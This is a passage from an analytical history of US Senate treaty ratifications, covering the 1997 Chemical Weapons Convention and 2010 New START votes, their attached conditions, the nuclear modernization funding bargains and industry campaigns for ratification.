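The demand about inspectors was the mildest. The convention already allowed the United States to reject individual inspectors, and the 1996 resolution had said it should. A blanket ban would have damaged inspections without preventing ratification.

Articles X and XI caused the most serious argument. Article X commits members to help one another defend against chemical attack, and article XI says the convention should not hamper trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. Helms argued that Russia or China could use the two articles to justify building a chemical plant in Iran, just as Russia was already citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to justify selling reactors. Dick Cheney, Bush's defence secretary, wrote to the committee that the articles would greatly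 speed the spread of chemical weapons.

Biden answered that the 30 countries of the Australia Group had promised to keep their export controls. Condition 7 requires the President to certify every year that those controls still work. If he cannot, he has to ask the Senate for a resolution supporting continued membership in the Convention. Biden's answer was reasonable for countries in the Australia Group, but Russia and China were not members.

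On 24 April the Senate struck all five conditions. Each motion needed only a simple majority, so with 45 Democrats in the Senate, supporters needed just a few Republican votes. Approving the convention was harder, because supporters needed 22 Republicans even if every Democrat voted in favour.

### Clinton's letter to Lott and the final vote

Dole had endorsed the convention at the White House the day before. He said the 28 conditions provided "adequate safeguards to protect American interests". Helms pointed out that seven months earlier Dole had demanded a truly global and verifiable treaty, and those two demands were among the conditions Dole was now willing to drop. The agreed conditions may have changed Dole's mind, but he was also no longer running against Clinton.

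Lott announced his support only on the night of the vote. Clinton had sent him a letter promising that he would be prepared to withdraw from the convention if other countries used articles X and XI in ways that endangered American security. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997) reports that Lott called this an "unprecedented" and "ironclad commitment". That was an overstatement, since the convention already allowed any member to leave on 90 days' notice and the letter did not oblige Clinton to do so. But the letter gave Lott an answer to the strongest objection without renegotiating the convention.

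The Senate consented to ratification by 74 to 26 (Voteview, *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51*). All 45 Democrats voted yes. Republicans split 29 to 26 in favor, and Helms voted no.

Nobody can say exactly how many of the 29 Republicans the conditions won over, because between September and April the election also passed, the deadline approached, and both Dole and Lott came out in favour. The conditions probably helped most by giving those two leaders a public reason to support the convention. Clinton had only seven votes to spare, so he could not safely have done without Lott's support.

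The next day, in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) promised to carry out all 28 conditions "without prejudice" to his constitutional powers. He did the same with the Flank Document three weeks later.

### What the bargain cost

After the vote Helms said he took comfort that the convention was "much less harmful than it would have been", but some of his changes themselves harmed inspections. Biden and Lugar both noticed that opponents called the convention too weak to catch cheaters and also too intrusive for American business. The agreed conditions addressed the concern about business partly at the expense of catching cheaters, because stronger protection for an American factory against foreign inspectors weakens the case for demanding full access to a Russian or Iranian one.

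The warrant rule has mattered less than it might have, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Congress did more damage after ratification. It did not pass the law needed for inspections of American industry until October 1998, and those inspections began only in 2000. The law also lets the President refuse an inspection that he thinks may threaten national security, which went further than any of the 28 conditions.

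Condition 27 had little effect on the destruction of American chemical weapons. Congress had already ordered a search for alternatives to incineration, and the condition mainly confirmed that the search could continue. The convention set a destruction deadline of April 2007, with a possible extension of up to five years. The United States destroyed its last chemical weapon in July 2023, using a method other than incineration.

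Later events supported some of the opponents' warnings, including that the convention could not stop a determined cheater. In 1997 Helms accused Russia of developing a new generation of chemical agents to get around the convention, and the nerve agent used in Britain in 2018 belonged to a family that Soviet scientists had developed. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and later used chemical weapons again.

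Their conditions would have worked badly, though. Russia ratified in November 1997, so waiting for it would have kept the United States out of the convention for at least the first six months. North Korea has never joined, so if the Senate had kept the condition that such countries join first, the United States would still be outside the convention, without access to its inspections, and would have destroyed its own chemical weapons anyway under American law.

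The reorganization was harder to reverse than most of the conditions. Clinton permanently gave up an independent arms control agency in return for one treaty, and Helms could still hold up later business. That summer he refused even to hold a hearing for William Weld, a moderate Republican whom Clinton had nominated as ambassador to Mexico. Government Executive's *Nomination Wars* (1997) reported that when journalists asked Lott whether Weld deserved a hearing, he replied, "That's up to the chairman of the committee."

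## The New START vote of December 2010

John Kerry, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee in 2010, and Richard Lugar, its senior Republican, both supported New START. Barack Obama therefore did not have to make concessions to get a hearing, as Bill Clinton had for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Obama's problem was the full Senate, where the Democrats and independents together were eight votes short of two-thirds.

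### From Prague to the committee vote

Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the treaty in Prague on 8 April 2010, and Obama sent it to the Senate on 13 May. Walker reports that Rose Gottemoeller, the chief negotiator, hoped to finish that summer, while Majority Leader Harry Reid thought it might take until the new year.

Carl Levin counted 20 hearings and four briefings across three committees, according to the Congressional Record. His Armed Services Committee heard from officials and outside experts, including John Foster, who had testified against the 1963 test ban as director of Livermore. In closed sessions the committee examined the intelligence estimate on verification and the forces each country might deploy under the treaty.

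Senators also sent officials written questions, and General Kevin Chilton gave his assurance about a "sufficiently robust" deterrent in one of the replies. Senators outside the Foreign Relations Committee had less chance to ask. Mike Enzi complained that he still had unanswered questions in December, and that the administration had given senators only summaries of the negotiating record. The Reagan administration had supplied 31 volumes for the INF Treaty.

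On 14 September John McCain, the senior Republican on Armed Services, wrote to Kerry and Lugar with his minimum terms. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed them in its report. He wanted a binding prohibition on limits to missile defence, a long-term commitment to modernization, assurances about future arms control talks, and restrictions on what the Bilateral Consultative Commission could agree on.

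Reid later told the Senate that Lugar had written the resolution of ratification at Kerry's urging, to reflect Republican views. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *New START Treaty Resolution of Advice and Consent to Ratification* already partly met McCain's terms. It stated that any new limit on missile defence deployments would need the Senate's consent, and required the President to consult the committee's two leaders before the commission considered certain proposals.

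The committee voted on 16 September. *Analysis of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee passage of the New START* (2010), from Council for Livable World, an advocacy group that supported the treaty, describes the meeting and gives approximate vote counts. John Barrasso of Wyoming tried to remove the preamble's language on missile defence and lost by about 6 to 12. Kerry was more flexible about the resolution. James Risch of Idaho won a compromise endorsing the modernization of missiles, bombers and submarines, and senators rewrote Jim DeMint's statement on missile defence until it could pass by voice vote.

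The committee approved the resolution 14 to 4. Lugar, Bob Corker of Tennessee and Johnny Isakson of Georgia were the only Republicans who voted in favour. Risch voted no despite his compromise, and DeMint missed the vote.

### Kyl and the decision not to wait

The Senate had not taken up the treaty by the midterm elections of 2 November, in which Republicans gained six seats, according to Physics Today's *START clears Senate on 71-26 vote*. Obama could still seek a vote in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the new Congress met in January, when defeated and retiring senators were still in office.

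Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Senate Republican, had been bargaining with the White House for months, mainly over money for nuclear modernization. The administration raised its ten-year plan to about $85 billion, but the talks broke down in November. Kyl argued that the Senate did not have time to handle the treaty properly along with everything else Reid wanted to pass.

Waiting until January would have made ratification harder. If every Democrat and independent supported the treaty, it needed nine Republican votes in a full Senate in December and would need 14 in January. Three of the Republicans who eventually voted yes, Robert Bennett, Judd Gregg and George Voinovich, were also leaving. If the other Republican supporters had still voted yes and no new Republican had joined them, the treaty would have had 63 votes, four too few. Some newcomers might have voted for it, but Obama would have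 had to bargain with them from the beginning, and the treaty would have had to go through the committee again.

Roger Wicker of Mississippi objected that voters had just chosen a very different Congress, which is a fair complaint about any major decision in a lame-duck session. Levin answered that the outgoing Congress had followed the negotiations and held the hearings, so it knew the treaty better than its successor would. American inspectors had also been out of Russia for a year, and the Director of National Intelligence said "the sooner, the better" about bringing the treaty into force.

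Obama could do without Kyl if he found nine other Republicans, so the administration approached them separately. According to The Hill's *Senate ratifies long-stalled nuclear arms treaty with strong bipartisan support*, Obama wrote to Lamar Alexander of Tennessee and Thad Cochran of Mississippi about modernization and to Minority Leader Mitch McConnell about missile defence. Vice President Joe Biden called his former Republican colleagues.

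Kyl made this easier by organizing the opposition so late. He later said he had not urged any colleague to vote no until Reid moved to end debate on 19 December. That day Kyl and McConnell both came out against the treaty on television. Council for Livable World's *New Start Treaty* (2010) describes "plenty of worry Sunday night" among supporters. On 21 December Alexander, the third-ranking Republican, announced that he would vote yes.

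### Amendments to the text

Kerry and Lugar opposed every amendment to the treaty or its preamble, because Russia would have had to agree to the new wording. They offered to address the same concerns in the resolution. The table shows the first five attempts to change the text, with the votes and Republican defections that Isaacs and Reif recorded day by day in *New START Debate*.

| Date | Senator | Proposed change | For–against | Republicans against |
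|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December | McCain (Arizona) | Delete the preamble's link between offensive and defensive weapons | 37–59 | Bennett, Lugar, Voinovich |
| 19 December | Risch (Idaho) | Add a link between long-range and tactical weapons to the preamble | 32–60 | Alexander, Bennett, Corker, Gregg, Lugar |
| 20 December | James Inhofe (Oklahoma) | Increase the number of inspections | 33–64 | Alexander, Bennett, Corker, Gregg, Isakson, Lugar, Murkowski, Voinovich |
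| 20 December | John Thune (South Dakota) | Allow more deployed missiles and bombers | 33–64 | Alexander, Bennett, Collins, Corker, Gregg, Lugar, Murkowski, Voinovich |
| 20 December | George LeMieux (Florida) | Require talks on tactical weapons within a year | 35–62 | Alexander, Bennett, Corker, Gregg, Lugar, Voinovich |

Every Republican in the last column later voted for the treaty. But voting for an amendment did not necessarily mean opposing the treaty. Democrats could defeat any amendment without Republican help, so a Republican who favoured the treaty could safely support a popular change. The roll call in the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4847* (2010) shows that seven of the treaty's 13 Republican supporters had voted for LeMieux's amendment.

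Kyl complained that if senators could not change even a comma, the Senate was a "rubberstamp". Moscow might have accepted some of the changes, since extra inspections, for example, would have applied to both countries. But new talks would also have let Russia reopen its own demands, and there would have been no inspections in the meantime.

Senators had more success amending the resolution. The Senate accepted four amendments, though Enzi wrongly complained that it had accepted only two. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2010) lists the two adopted on 21 December, which became conditions 11 and 12, and the Senate added conditions 13 and 14 the next day. Kyl said the majority had accepted Republican amendments only after their sponsors agreed to water them down.

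### Missile defence and the preamble

The treaty's preamble recognized an "interrelationship" between offensive and defensive weapons that would become more important as the two countries reduced their arsenals. It added that "current" defences did not undermine either side's offensive weapons, which left open whether Russia would object to future ones. In a separate statement at the signing, Russia warned that it might withdraw from the treaty if American defences grew enough to threaten its nuclear forces.

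Republicans feared that the preamble would give Russia a way to pressure later presidents, though few thought it was legally binding. Mark Kirk of Illinois, who had just joined the Senate, argued that the United States might slow work on defences against Iran to keep Russia in the treaty. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had testified that neither the Bush nor the Obama administration had tried to build defences that would make Russia's arsenal useless.

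There was a precedent that supported the treaty's defenders. One Republican who backed it pointed out that Moscow had issued a similar warning in 1991, when it tied START I to continued American compliance with the ABM Treaty. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and more than doubled its annual missile defence spending between 1991 and 2010, but Russia stayed in START I.

McCain's amendment would have deleted the disputed passage from the preamble. While senators were debating it on 18 December, Obama sent his letter promising to continue missile defence work in Europe. The amendment failed that day, and Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut, an independent, was the only non-Republican to vote for it.

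Corker then turned the demand into a condition. His first version, in the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4904, as Modified* (2010), already included changes that Kerry's staff had suggested. It required the President to tell Russia that improved American defences would not threaten the strategic balance or justify leaving the treaty. The final version, condition 14, specified that the defences were for threats "from nations such as North Korea and Iran", which probably made the message less provocative to Moscow. The amendment also added the understanding that the preamble imposed no legal obligation.

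McCain, whose name Corker put first on the amendment, called it helpful but still thought the Senate should have removed the passage. He also objected that the message would go to the Russian government but not to its parliament. The condition also had limited force at home. It listed "all phases" of the planned European defences as American policy, but the administration cancelled the fourth in 2013.

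### Tactical nuclear weapons

New START did not cover tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range and meant mainly for the battlefield. A bipartisan commission estimated that Russia had about 3,800 of them and the United States fewer than 500. Susan Collins of Maine also worried that terrorists could steal tactical weapons.

LeMieux's amendment would have added a sentence on tactical weapons to Article I of the treaty: "The Parties shall enter into negotiations within one year of ratification". He insisted that this was not a poison pill, and that putting it in the treaty was the only way to make sure the talks happened. Kerry agreed with the aim but argued that Russia would discuss tactical weapons only after New START was in force. He promised to cover the subject in the resolution instead.

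The committee's resolution already urged the President to pursue such talks. The day after rejecting LeMieux's treaty amendment, the Senate adopted a modified version of another of his amendments as condition 12, which made the request binding. The President had to promise to seek talks within a year and certify that the United States would consult its NATO allies first and keep missile defences out of the talks. Unlike the treaty amendment, condition 12 did not oblige Russia to negotiate.

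On 3 December, Collins wrote to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton that the disparity in tactical weapons was the remaining issue the administration had to resolve before she could support the treaty, and she asked for a written plan. Clinton and Gates replied that the administration was committed to seeking reductions in Russia's tactical weapons, and that talks were unlikely unless New START entered into force. Although the letter offered little beyond existing policy, Collins printed it in the Congressional Record and voted for the treaty, while LeMieux voted against it despite having obtained a binding condition.

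The United States had until February 2012, a year after New START entered into force, to seek the promised talks, but Russia never agreed to negotiate on its tactical weapons. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, had told senators in July 2010 that New START left these weapons out because the Russians did not want to discuss them. Kerry may have been right that Russia would not talk without New START, but the treaty was not enough to get Russia to negotiate. When New START expired in February 2026, no agreement limited these weapons.

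### Conventional long-range strike

Under its Conventional Prompt Global Strike programme, the Pentagon wanted non-nuclear weapons that could hit distant targets quickly. One option was to put conventional warheads on long-range missiles. The treaty allowed this but, like START I, counted those missiles and warheads towards the same limits as nuclear ones, so each conventional missile would take a place that a nuclear missile could have filled.

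Kyl objected that the Senate had advised the administration, in the previous defence bill, not to negotiate limits on these weapons. Exempting them would have meant changing the treaty's counting rules, which would have required Russia's agreement. No such amendment came to a vote on the floor. In committee, Inhofe's proposal to promote both new nuclear launchers and prompt global strike failed by about 5 to 14, but it would have added a provision to the resolution without reopening the treaty.

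The committee's resolution had largely settled this dispute in September. Condition 6 required the President to report to two Senate committees before the treaty entered into force. The report had to list every conventional weapon of this kind under development, state whether the treaty's limits applied to each, and assess each one's costs and risks. It also had to suggest ways to help Russia tell a conventional weapon from a nuclear one. If the President later decided he needed more conventional missiles than would fit within the limits, he had to consult the Senate immediately.

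One of the resolution's understandings stated that future long-range conventional weapons, including gliding ones, would not automatically fall under the treaty's limits if they did not fit its definitions. On 22 December Kyl still called the treaty's limits unfortunate, but he counted the report required by condition 6 as progress.

### The other business of the session

The Senate considered the treaty alongside a tax bill, government funding, the defence authorization bill, immigration, food safety, health care for responders to the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the repeal of "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", the ban on openly gay people serving in the military. On 17 December Isaacs and Reif noted that some Republicans were threatening to vote against New START because Reid kept interrupting the debate with other bills, but they could not tell whether the threats were serious.

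The two senators most likely to have acted on such a threat were McCain and Lindsey Graham of South Carolina. Both voted on 15 December to begin debate on the treaty, which did not commit them to supporting it. The Senate repealed "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" three days later, over McCain's fierce opposition, and both senators voted against New START on 22 December. The timing suggests a link, but both gave missile defence as a reason. McCain had been raising it since before the signing, and Graham demanded on 19 December that Russia first accept the fourth phase of the European defences.

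There is better evidence that the other bills affected the schedule, though none of it shows that any senator traded a treaty vote for another bill. A Republican leadership aide told a Wall Street Journal reporter that Reid's decision to allow debate on 15 and 16 December "went a long way" towards satisfying Republicans. Reid withdrew a large spending bill on 16 December because it lacked votes, which saved the 50 to 60 hours that a full reading might have taken. On 22 December senators reached a deal on the health care bill and agreed to vote on five judges immediately after the treaty. Most senators wanted to go home for Christmas, and Kyl cut short his closing speech because colleagues had planes to catch.

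### The roll call

The Senate approved the resolution on 22 December by 71 to 26, with Biden presiding. Christopher Bond, Sam Brownback and Jim Bunning, all Republicans, were absent, and Bunning let it be known that he would have voted no. All 58 Democrats and independents voted yes, so the treaty needed seven Republicans and got 13:

- Lamar Alexander and Bob Corker (Tennessee)
- Susan Collins and Olympia Snowe (Maine)
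- Robert Bennett (Utah)
- Scott Brown (Massachusetts)
- Thad Cochran (Mississippi)
- Judd Gregg (New Hampshire)
- Johnny Isakson (Georgia)
- Mike Johanns (Nebraska)
- Richard Lugar (Indiana)
- Lisa Murkowski (Alaska)
- George Voinovich (Ohio)

All four Republicans from New England voted yes. Alexander and Corker represented Tennessee, where the government planned to build the new uranium plant covered by condition 13.

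Home-state interests could also give senators a reason to oppose the treaty. Enzi wanted the administration to guarantee a specific number of land-based missiles, some of which were at a base in Wyoming. The committee had already rejected a similar proposal from Barrasso because Kerry thought the President needed flexibility. Enzi and Barrasso, Wyoming's two senators, both voted against the treaty.

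The Hill reported that Kerry won the last Republican votes by accepting Kyl's amendment on modernization and another on missile defence. That probably overstates the amendments' effect, because 67 senators had voted to end debate the day before and three absent senators also planned to support the treaty. Johanns is the senator most likely to have been won over. He had not voted to end debate, but the next day he cosponsored the missile defence amendment and then voted for the treaty. Other senators may also have counted on getting that amendment, because Corker had introduced it on 20 December.

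Kyl, McCain and LeMieux sponsored or cosponsored all four amendments the Senate added on the floor, and all three voted against the treaty. McConnell also voted no, despite Obama's letter. The concessions could still help the White House if they reassured other Republicans. Isakson, for example, told the Senate that the resolution had settled his concerns about missile defence and modernization.

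Kyl warned that he would be less restrained if Obama brought back the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and that he would urge every colleague to oppose it. Obama never asked the Senate for another vote on that treaty.

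## Nuclear modernization money promised for votes, and what was delivered

Jon Kyl voted against New START, but the promises of nuclear weapons money he had helped to extract remained in place, and later presidents and Congresses had to decide whether to fund them.

### The Section 1251 plan

Congress asked for a nuclear modernization plan before the New START treaty existed. According to notes in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters*, Section 1251 of the defence law of October 2009 required a report on the nuclear stockpile, the laboratories and factories that maintain it, and the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry the weapons. The administration delivered the first version on 13 May 2010, the day it sent New START to the Senate.

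The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, builds and maintains the warheads under a budget heading called weapons activities, while the Pentagon buys the missiles, submarines and bombers. The bargaining in 2010 was mostly about the NNSA's funding.

| Date of figure | Amount | Agency | Fiscal years covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | $7.0 billion | NNSA | 2011 |
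| May 2010 | About $80 billion | NNSA | 2011–2020 |
| November 2010 | $4.1 billion on top of the May plan | NNSA | 2012–2016 |
| November 2010 | Just over $85 billion | NNSA | 2011–2020 |
| November 2010 | About $100 billion | Pentagon | 2011–2020 |

The May total is the one usually cited. The November figures for the NNSA come from the White House's *An Enduring Commitment to the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (2010). The Pentagon total comes from Reif's *New START and Nuclear Modernization Funding* (2013), a defence of the administration published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

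The White House projected that spending on weapons activities would grow from $6.4 billion in fiscal 2010 to between $9.4 and $9.8 billion in fiscal 2020. These figures include expected inflation, so they overstate the real increase. Raising the 2010 budget by 2 percent a year would have cost about $71 billion over the decade, roughly $14 billion less than the plan. Some of that difference made up for earlier neglect, since the NNSA's weapons budget had lost about a fifth of its purchasing power between fiscal 2005 and 2010, according to the *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010).

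The November increase included $340 million for two buildings, the plutonium facility at Los Alamos in New Mexico and the uranium plant in Tennessee. Their designs were only 45 percent complete. The White House estimated that the plutonium facility would cost $3.7 to $5.8 billion and the uranium plant $4.2 to $6.5 billion, and warned that both estimates could change. The combined range was $4.4 billion wide, more than the whole November increase.

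### What conditions 9, 11 and 13 required

Condition 9, as printed in the Congressional Record, contains the strongest but least binding language about money. It is "the sense of the Senate" that the United States is committed to providing resources "at a minimum at the levels" in the ten-year plan. A later president or Congress could ignore that opinion without breaking any rule.

Condition 9 required the President only to report to Congress within 60 days if funding fell short or if the work needed more money than the plan had estimated. The report had to propose a remedy, but he did not have to fix the shortfall.

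Condition 11, the certification on bombers, missiles and submarines, also covered the industry that makes rocket motors. It specified no quantities, dates or prices. Because the wording was "modernize or replace", a president could arguably have met it by refurbishing old missiles. The resolution reported by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had 13 declarations and the final version has 12, so the Senate probably turned James Risch's compromise on modernization from a declaration into this condition.

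Condition 13 promised faster design of the two buildings only "to the extent possible", and a request for full funding only "upon completion" of the design phase. The second promise had no effect until the design was complete, so an administration could put off the request indefinitely by slowing the design.

None of these conditions appropriated money, because appropriations also need House approval and the House has no role in a resolution of ratification. A president's certified intention describes only what he plans when he signs it, so changing his mind two years later would not make the certification false.

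Barack Obama went somewhat further than the resolution required. On 7 February 2011, two days after the treaty took effect, his *Memorandum on the Report on the United States Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Obama, 2011) ordered the defence and energy secretaries to update the plan every year. The updates made it easier to see when a budget fell short, though they also let officials revise the plan.

### What Congress and the administration delivered

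The first cut came almost immediately, on 11 February 2011, when Hal Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, introduced a spending bill that gave weapons activities $312.4 million less than Obama had requested for that year. Congress restored some of the money, but funding remained below the plan. For fiscal 2012, House Republicans cut almost $600 million, and Congress again restored part of it. The Budget Control Act of August 2011 also limited the growth of all defence spending.

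On a plain reading, condition 9 required Obama to send Congress a report on each of those shortfalls, but it did not require Congress to provide the money.

In 2012 the administration itself put off the plutonium building by at least five years. Reif explains that the rising costs of the uranium plant and of refurbishing the B61 bomb had left too little money for it, and that officials had found cheaper ways to do the plutonium work in existing buildings. The appropriations committees of both houses supported the decision. The government never built the facility. It kept the uranium plant, but later cost estimates exceeded $6.5 billion, the top of the 2010 range. The Pentagon also delayed its new missile submarine by two years.

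Some Republicans accused Obama of breaking his word, and the House Armed Services Committee tried to block money for carrying out New START. Reif answered that the administration had described its figures as a "snapshot in time" and not "fixed in stone", and that House Republicans had made the first cuts. He added that Obama's request for fiscal 2014 was nearly $1.5 billion above what Congress had spent on weapons programmes in fiscal 2010.

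Reif is right about 2011 and 2012, but his conclusion that the House, not the administration, started the reductions conflicts with his own account of the plutonium building. The 2014 request also does little to support that conclusion, because the administration asked for about $7.9 billion, half a billion less than the $8.4 billion in the plan, before Congress had voted.

The Republicans' charge of bad faith is also hard to support, because the administration had said openly in November 2010 that the buildings were half designed and might cost more. Reif advised them to blame their own party. That criticism was fair for the House members who had cut the budget, but the 13 Republican senators who voted for the treaty had no control over Rogers's committee.

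Congress did provide the money later, and by fiscal 2020, the last year of the plan, it was appropriating about $12.5 billion for weapons activities, well over the $9.8 billion at the top of the White House's range.

### The cost since then

The Congressional Budget Office must give Congress a ten-year cost projection for nuclear forces every two years. The figures below come from its reports *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028*, *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2023 to 2032* and *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025).

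| Year of estimate | Period covered | Total for the Pentagon and the Energy Department |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017–2026 | $400 billion |
| 2019 | 2019–2028 | $494 billion |
| 2021 | 2021–2030 | $634 billion |
| 2023 | 2023–2032 | $756 billion |
| 2025 | 2025–2034 | $946 billion |

The $946 billion estimate is not directly comparable with the $185 billion in the 2010 plan, so it would be wrong to conclude that costs had grown fivefold. The newer total includes $357 billion to operate and sustain the forces and $129 billion for likely cost overruns. The remaining $460 billion is for modernization: $309 billion for delivery systems and their weapons, $72 billion for laboratories and factories, and $79 billion for command and warning systems. Part of the growth comes from the change in the years covered, because each new estimate drops two early years of design and adds two later years of production,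 which cost more.

In April 2026 the NNSA's administrator, Williams (2026), asked for $27.4 billion for weapons activities, nearly three times what the 2010 plan had projected for fiscal 2020. He told the House Armed Services Committee that the agency would no longer be "solely" a scientific steward of the stockpile and would focus on producing weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the NNSA as a whole, which also does non-proliferation work and builds naval reactors, received $25.4 billion for fiscal 2026 and expects to request $35.5 billion for fiscal 2031.

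The most troubled programme is Sentinel, the missile that will replace the land-based Minuteman III. In January 2024 its rising cost triggered the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which requires the Pentagon to report large overruns to Congress and justify continuing the programme. That July the Pentagon certified Sentinel at $140.9 billion, 81 percent more than the earlier estimate of $77.7 billion. Breaking Defense called the new figure "somewhat notional" because officials were still working out how to restructure the programme. The Congressional Budget Office's $946 billion estimate excludes this overrun, as Landay reported for Reuters.

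Officials blame the overrun on construction, not the missile. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the Minuteman silos but found many too old or too expensive to upgrade. In 2025 it decided to dig 450 new ones, up to 120 of which may be on land it does not yet own (Hadley, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, 2026). Officials said in February 2026 that a new cost estimate would take until the end of the year (Defense One, *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end*, 2026). Until then, they are treating $140.9 billion as a cap (SOFX, *Air Force Sets Early 2030s Target for Sentinel ICBM After Program Restructure*).

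### How much of this the treaty caused

The promises made to win votes for New START probably did not change nuclear modernization much. The Minuteman silos are more than 50 years old, and keeping land-based missiles would eventually have required any president to replace or rebuild them. Obama had asked for nearly 10 percent more for the NNSA in February 2010, before he signed the treaty, and his review of nuclear policy that spring committed him to modernizing the weapons complex. Those decisions were not wholly independent of the Senate, because 41 senators had demanded a modernization programme in December 2009.

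The $4.1 billion added in November is the part most likely to have been a side payment, since the White House announced it while still trying to win Kyl over, though it also reflected newer cost estimates. An upper estimate would attribute to the treaty all of the plan's growth beyond inflation, about $14 billion over ten years. The true figure for the NNSA is probably between the two. Both amounts are small compared with the increases after 2017, when the agency's budget rose far above the plan. New START cannot explain those increases, which came after Obama had left office and as the United States grew more worried about Russia and China.

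There is even less evidence that the treaty increased Pentagon spending. Condition 11 set no schedule, and the submarine was delayed by two years soon after Obama certified that he intended to modernize or replace it.

The treaty's main effect may have been on who supported the spending. All 58 Democrats and independents voted for a resolution that endorsed a modernized arsenal and new production facilities, and some of them might otherwise have opposed both.

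### A lasting consensus, or weapons that outlived the treaty?

On the favourable view, the bargain settled an argument between the parties. Republicans accepted limits on the arsenal, Democrats accepted new weapons, and both parties kept supporting the new weapons under three presidents. Some recent evidence supports this view. For fiscal 2026, both houses authorized more for weapons activities than the $20 billion requested, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In 2011, the House was cutting the same account. At an April 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator spoke approvingly of a "once-in-a-generation modernization of our triad", meaning the missiles, submarines and bombers.

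Critics answer that the country kept the weapons after the treaty's limits lapsed. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Donald Trump let New START expire without trying to negotiate a successor, and turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing its central limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* puts authorizations for selected nuclear programmes at nearly $30 billion in fiscal 2026 alone, and criticizes "over-budget and behind-schedule procurement of unnecessary weapon systems". Sentinel, which will replace one of the missiles covered by condition 11, will enter service in the early 2030s at the earliest, several years after the treaty ended.

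The critics are right about the sequence, but they cannot easily hold the treaty responsible for the weapons. If most of the spending would have happened anyway, New START secured fifteen years of limits and nine years of inspections for a few billion dollars, which was cheap. Supporters of the bargain have the same difficulty crediting it with the spending, because Russia's war in Ukraine and China's growing arsenal would have pushed both parties towards more nuclear spending even without the 2010 deal.

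The consensus was also lopsided, because the resolution contained several provisions for a funding shortfall but none that would reduce funding if the treaty lapsed. In February 2026, Jack Reed, who had voted for New START, appealed for a successor agreement, telling the committee there was still a chance for one. The 2010 bargain had never secured such an agreement.

### The commitment problem

In such a bargain, a senator votes once, and the Senate cannot take back its consent after the countries have exchanged instruments of ratification. The money, however, arrives in annual budgets. The 2010 plan needed ten of them, spread over five Congresses and two presidents, and presidents and Congresses cannot bind their successors to request or appropriate the money. A careful senator will therefore discount a ten-year promise and ask for more money, earlier money, or a condition that the President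 must meet before ratification.

After ratification, the senator's remaining threat is to stop the treaty from being carried out. New START gave both countries until February 2018 to come down to its limits, so the House Armed Services Committee had time to try this. But withholding the money to carry out the treaty for long enough would have put the United States in breach and given Russia a reason to stop its own reductions. A lawmaker who wants better plutonium facilities may not want that, so the threat is less believable.

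A president who pays before the vote cannot recover the money from a senator who then votes no. Kyl voted no after the November increase, much as undecided senators had accepted Jimmy Carter's defence increases in 1979 and asked for more. Spending on nuclear weapons is particularly unsuitable for winning votes because a president cannot reserve it for his supporters. Both of Wyoming's senators voted against New START, and the Air Force is now considering up to 30 new silo sites on land it would acquire around F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming.

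Congress could reduce the problem by appropriating money that the government could spend only after a treaty entered into force. The senator would then have a law instead of a promise, and the government would not spend the money if the treaty failed. The House would have to agree before the Senate voted on the treaty, and in December 2010 Harry Reid could not find the votes even for an ordinary spending bill. Congress would also find it hard to cover more than the first few years of a ten-year plan this way, and the plutonium building ran into trouble in the second year.

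Otherwise, each side has to rely on the other wanting to make deals again. If they feel cheated, senators can demand more in return for supporting the next treaty, and presidents can stop offering money in advance. Neither penalty has had much force since 2010, because the Senate has not voted on another nuclear arms treaty.

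## Industry, veterans and citizen campaigns

Outside groups can sometimes make it politically safe for a senator to vote with a president of the other party. The president can promise the senator weapons money but cannot provide that safety himself. Employers and newspapers in the senator's state can show that people there want the treaty, and engineers can explain whether its inspections would work in a real factory. A retired general or former party leader can provide political cover by giving the senator an answer to colleagues who call a yes vote disloyal.

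Krepon, Smithson and Parachini (1997) describe one such campaign in detail in *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Smithson and Parachini both worked to get the convention approved, so their account is more reliable on what the campaigners did than on how much it mattered.

### Why chemical companies backed inspections

Earlier arms control treaties had rarely affected private companies. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, gives the INF Treaty's inspections of missile factories as an exception. The Chemical Weapons Convention would affect about 2,000 American companies.

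The chemical industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade by 1997. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a copy of a White House bulletin, reports that the association's 193 members had over 90 percent of the country's capacity to make basic chemicals. A second association, with more than 260 mostly small companies, also supported the convention, as did drug and biotechnology groups.

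Fred Webber, the Manufacturers Association's president, told senators that his members had at first shared many of the opponents' worries, especially about proprietary information. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*, he said they had helped develop the inspection and record-keeping rules and put them through repeated "live-fire tests". Companies also helped the government design and test the reporting forms. They could therefore tell senators from experience that the forms were short and that inspections would not expose trade secrets. This was more convincing than the same assurance from an official.

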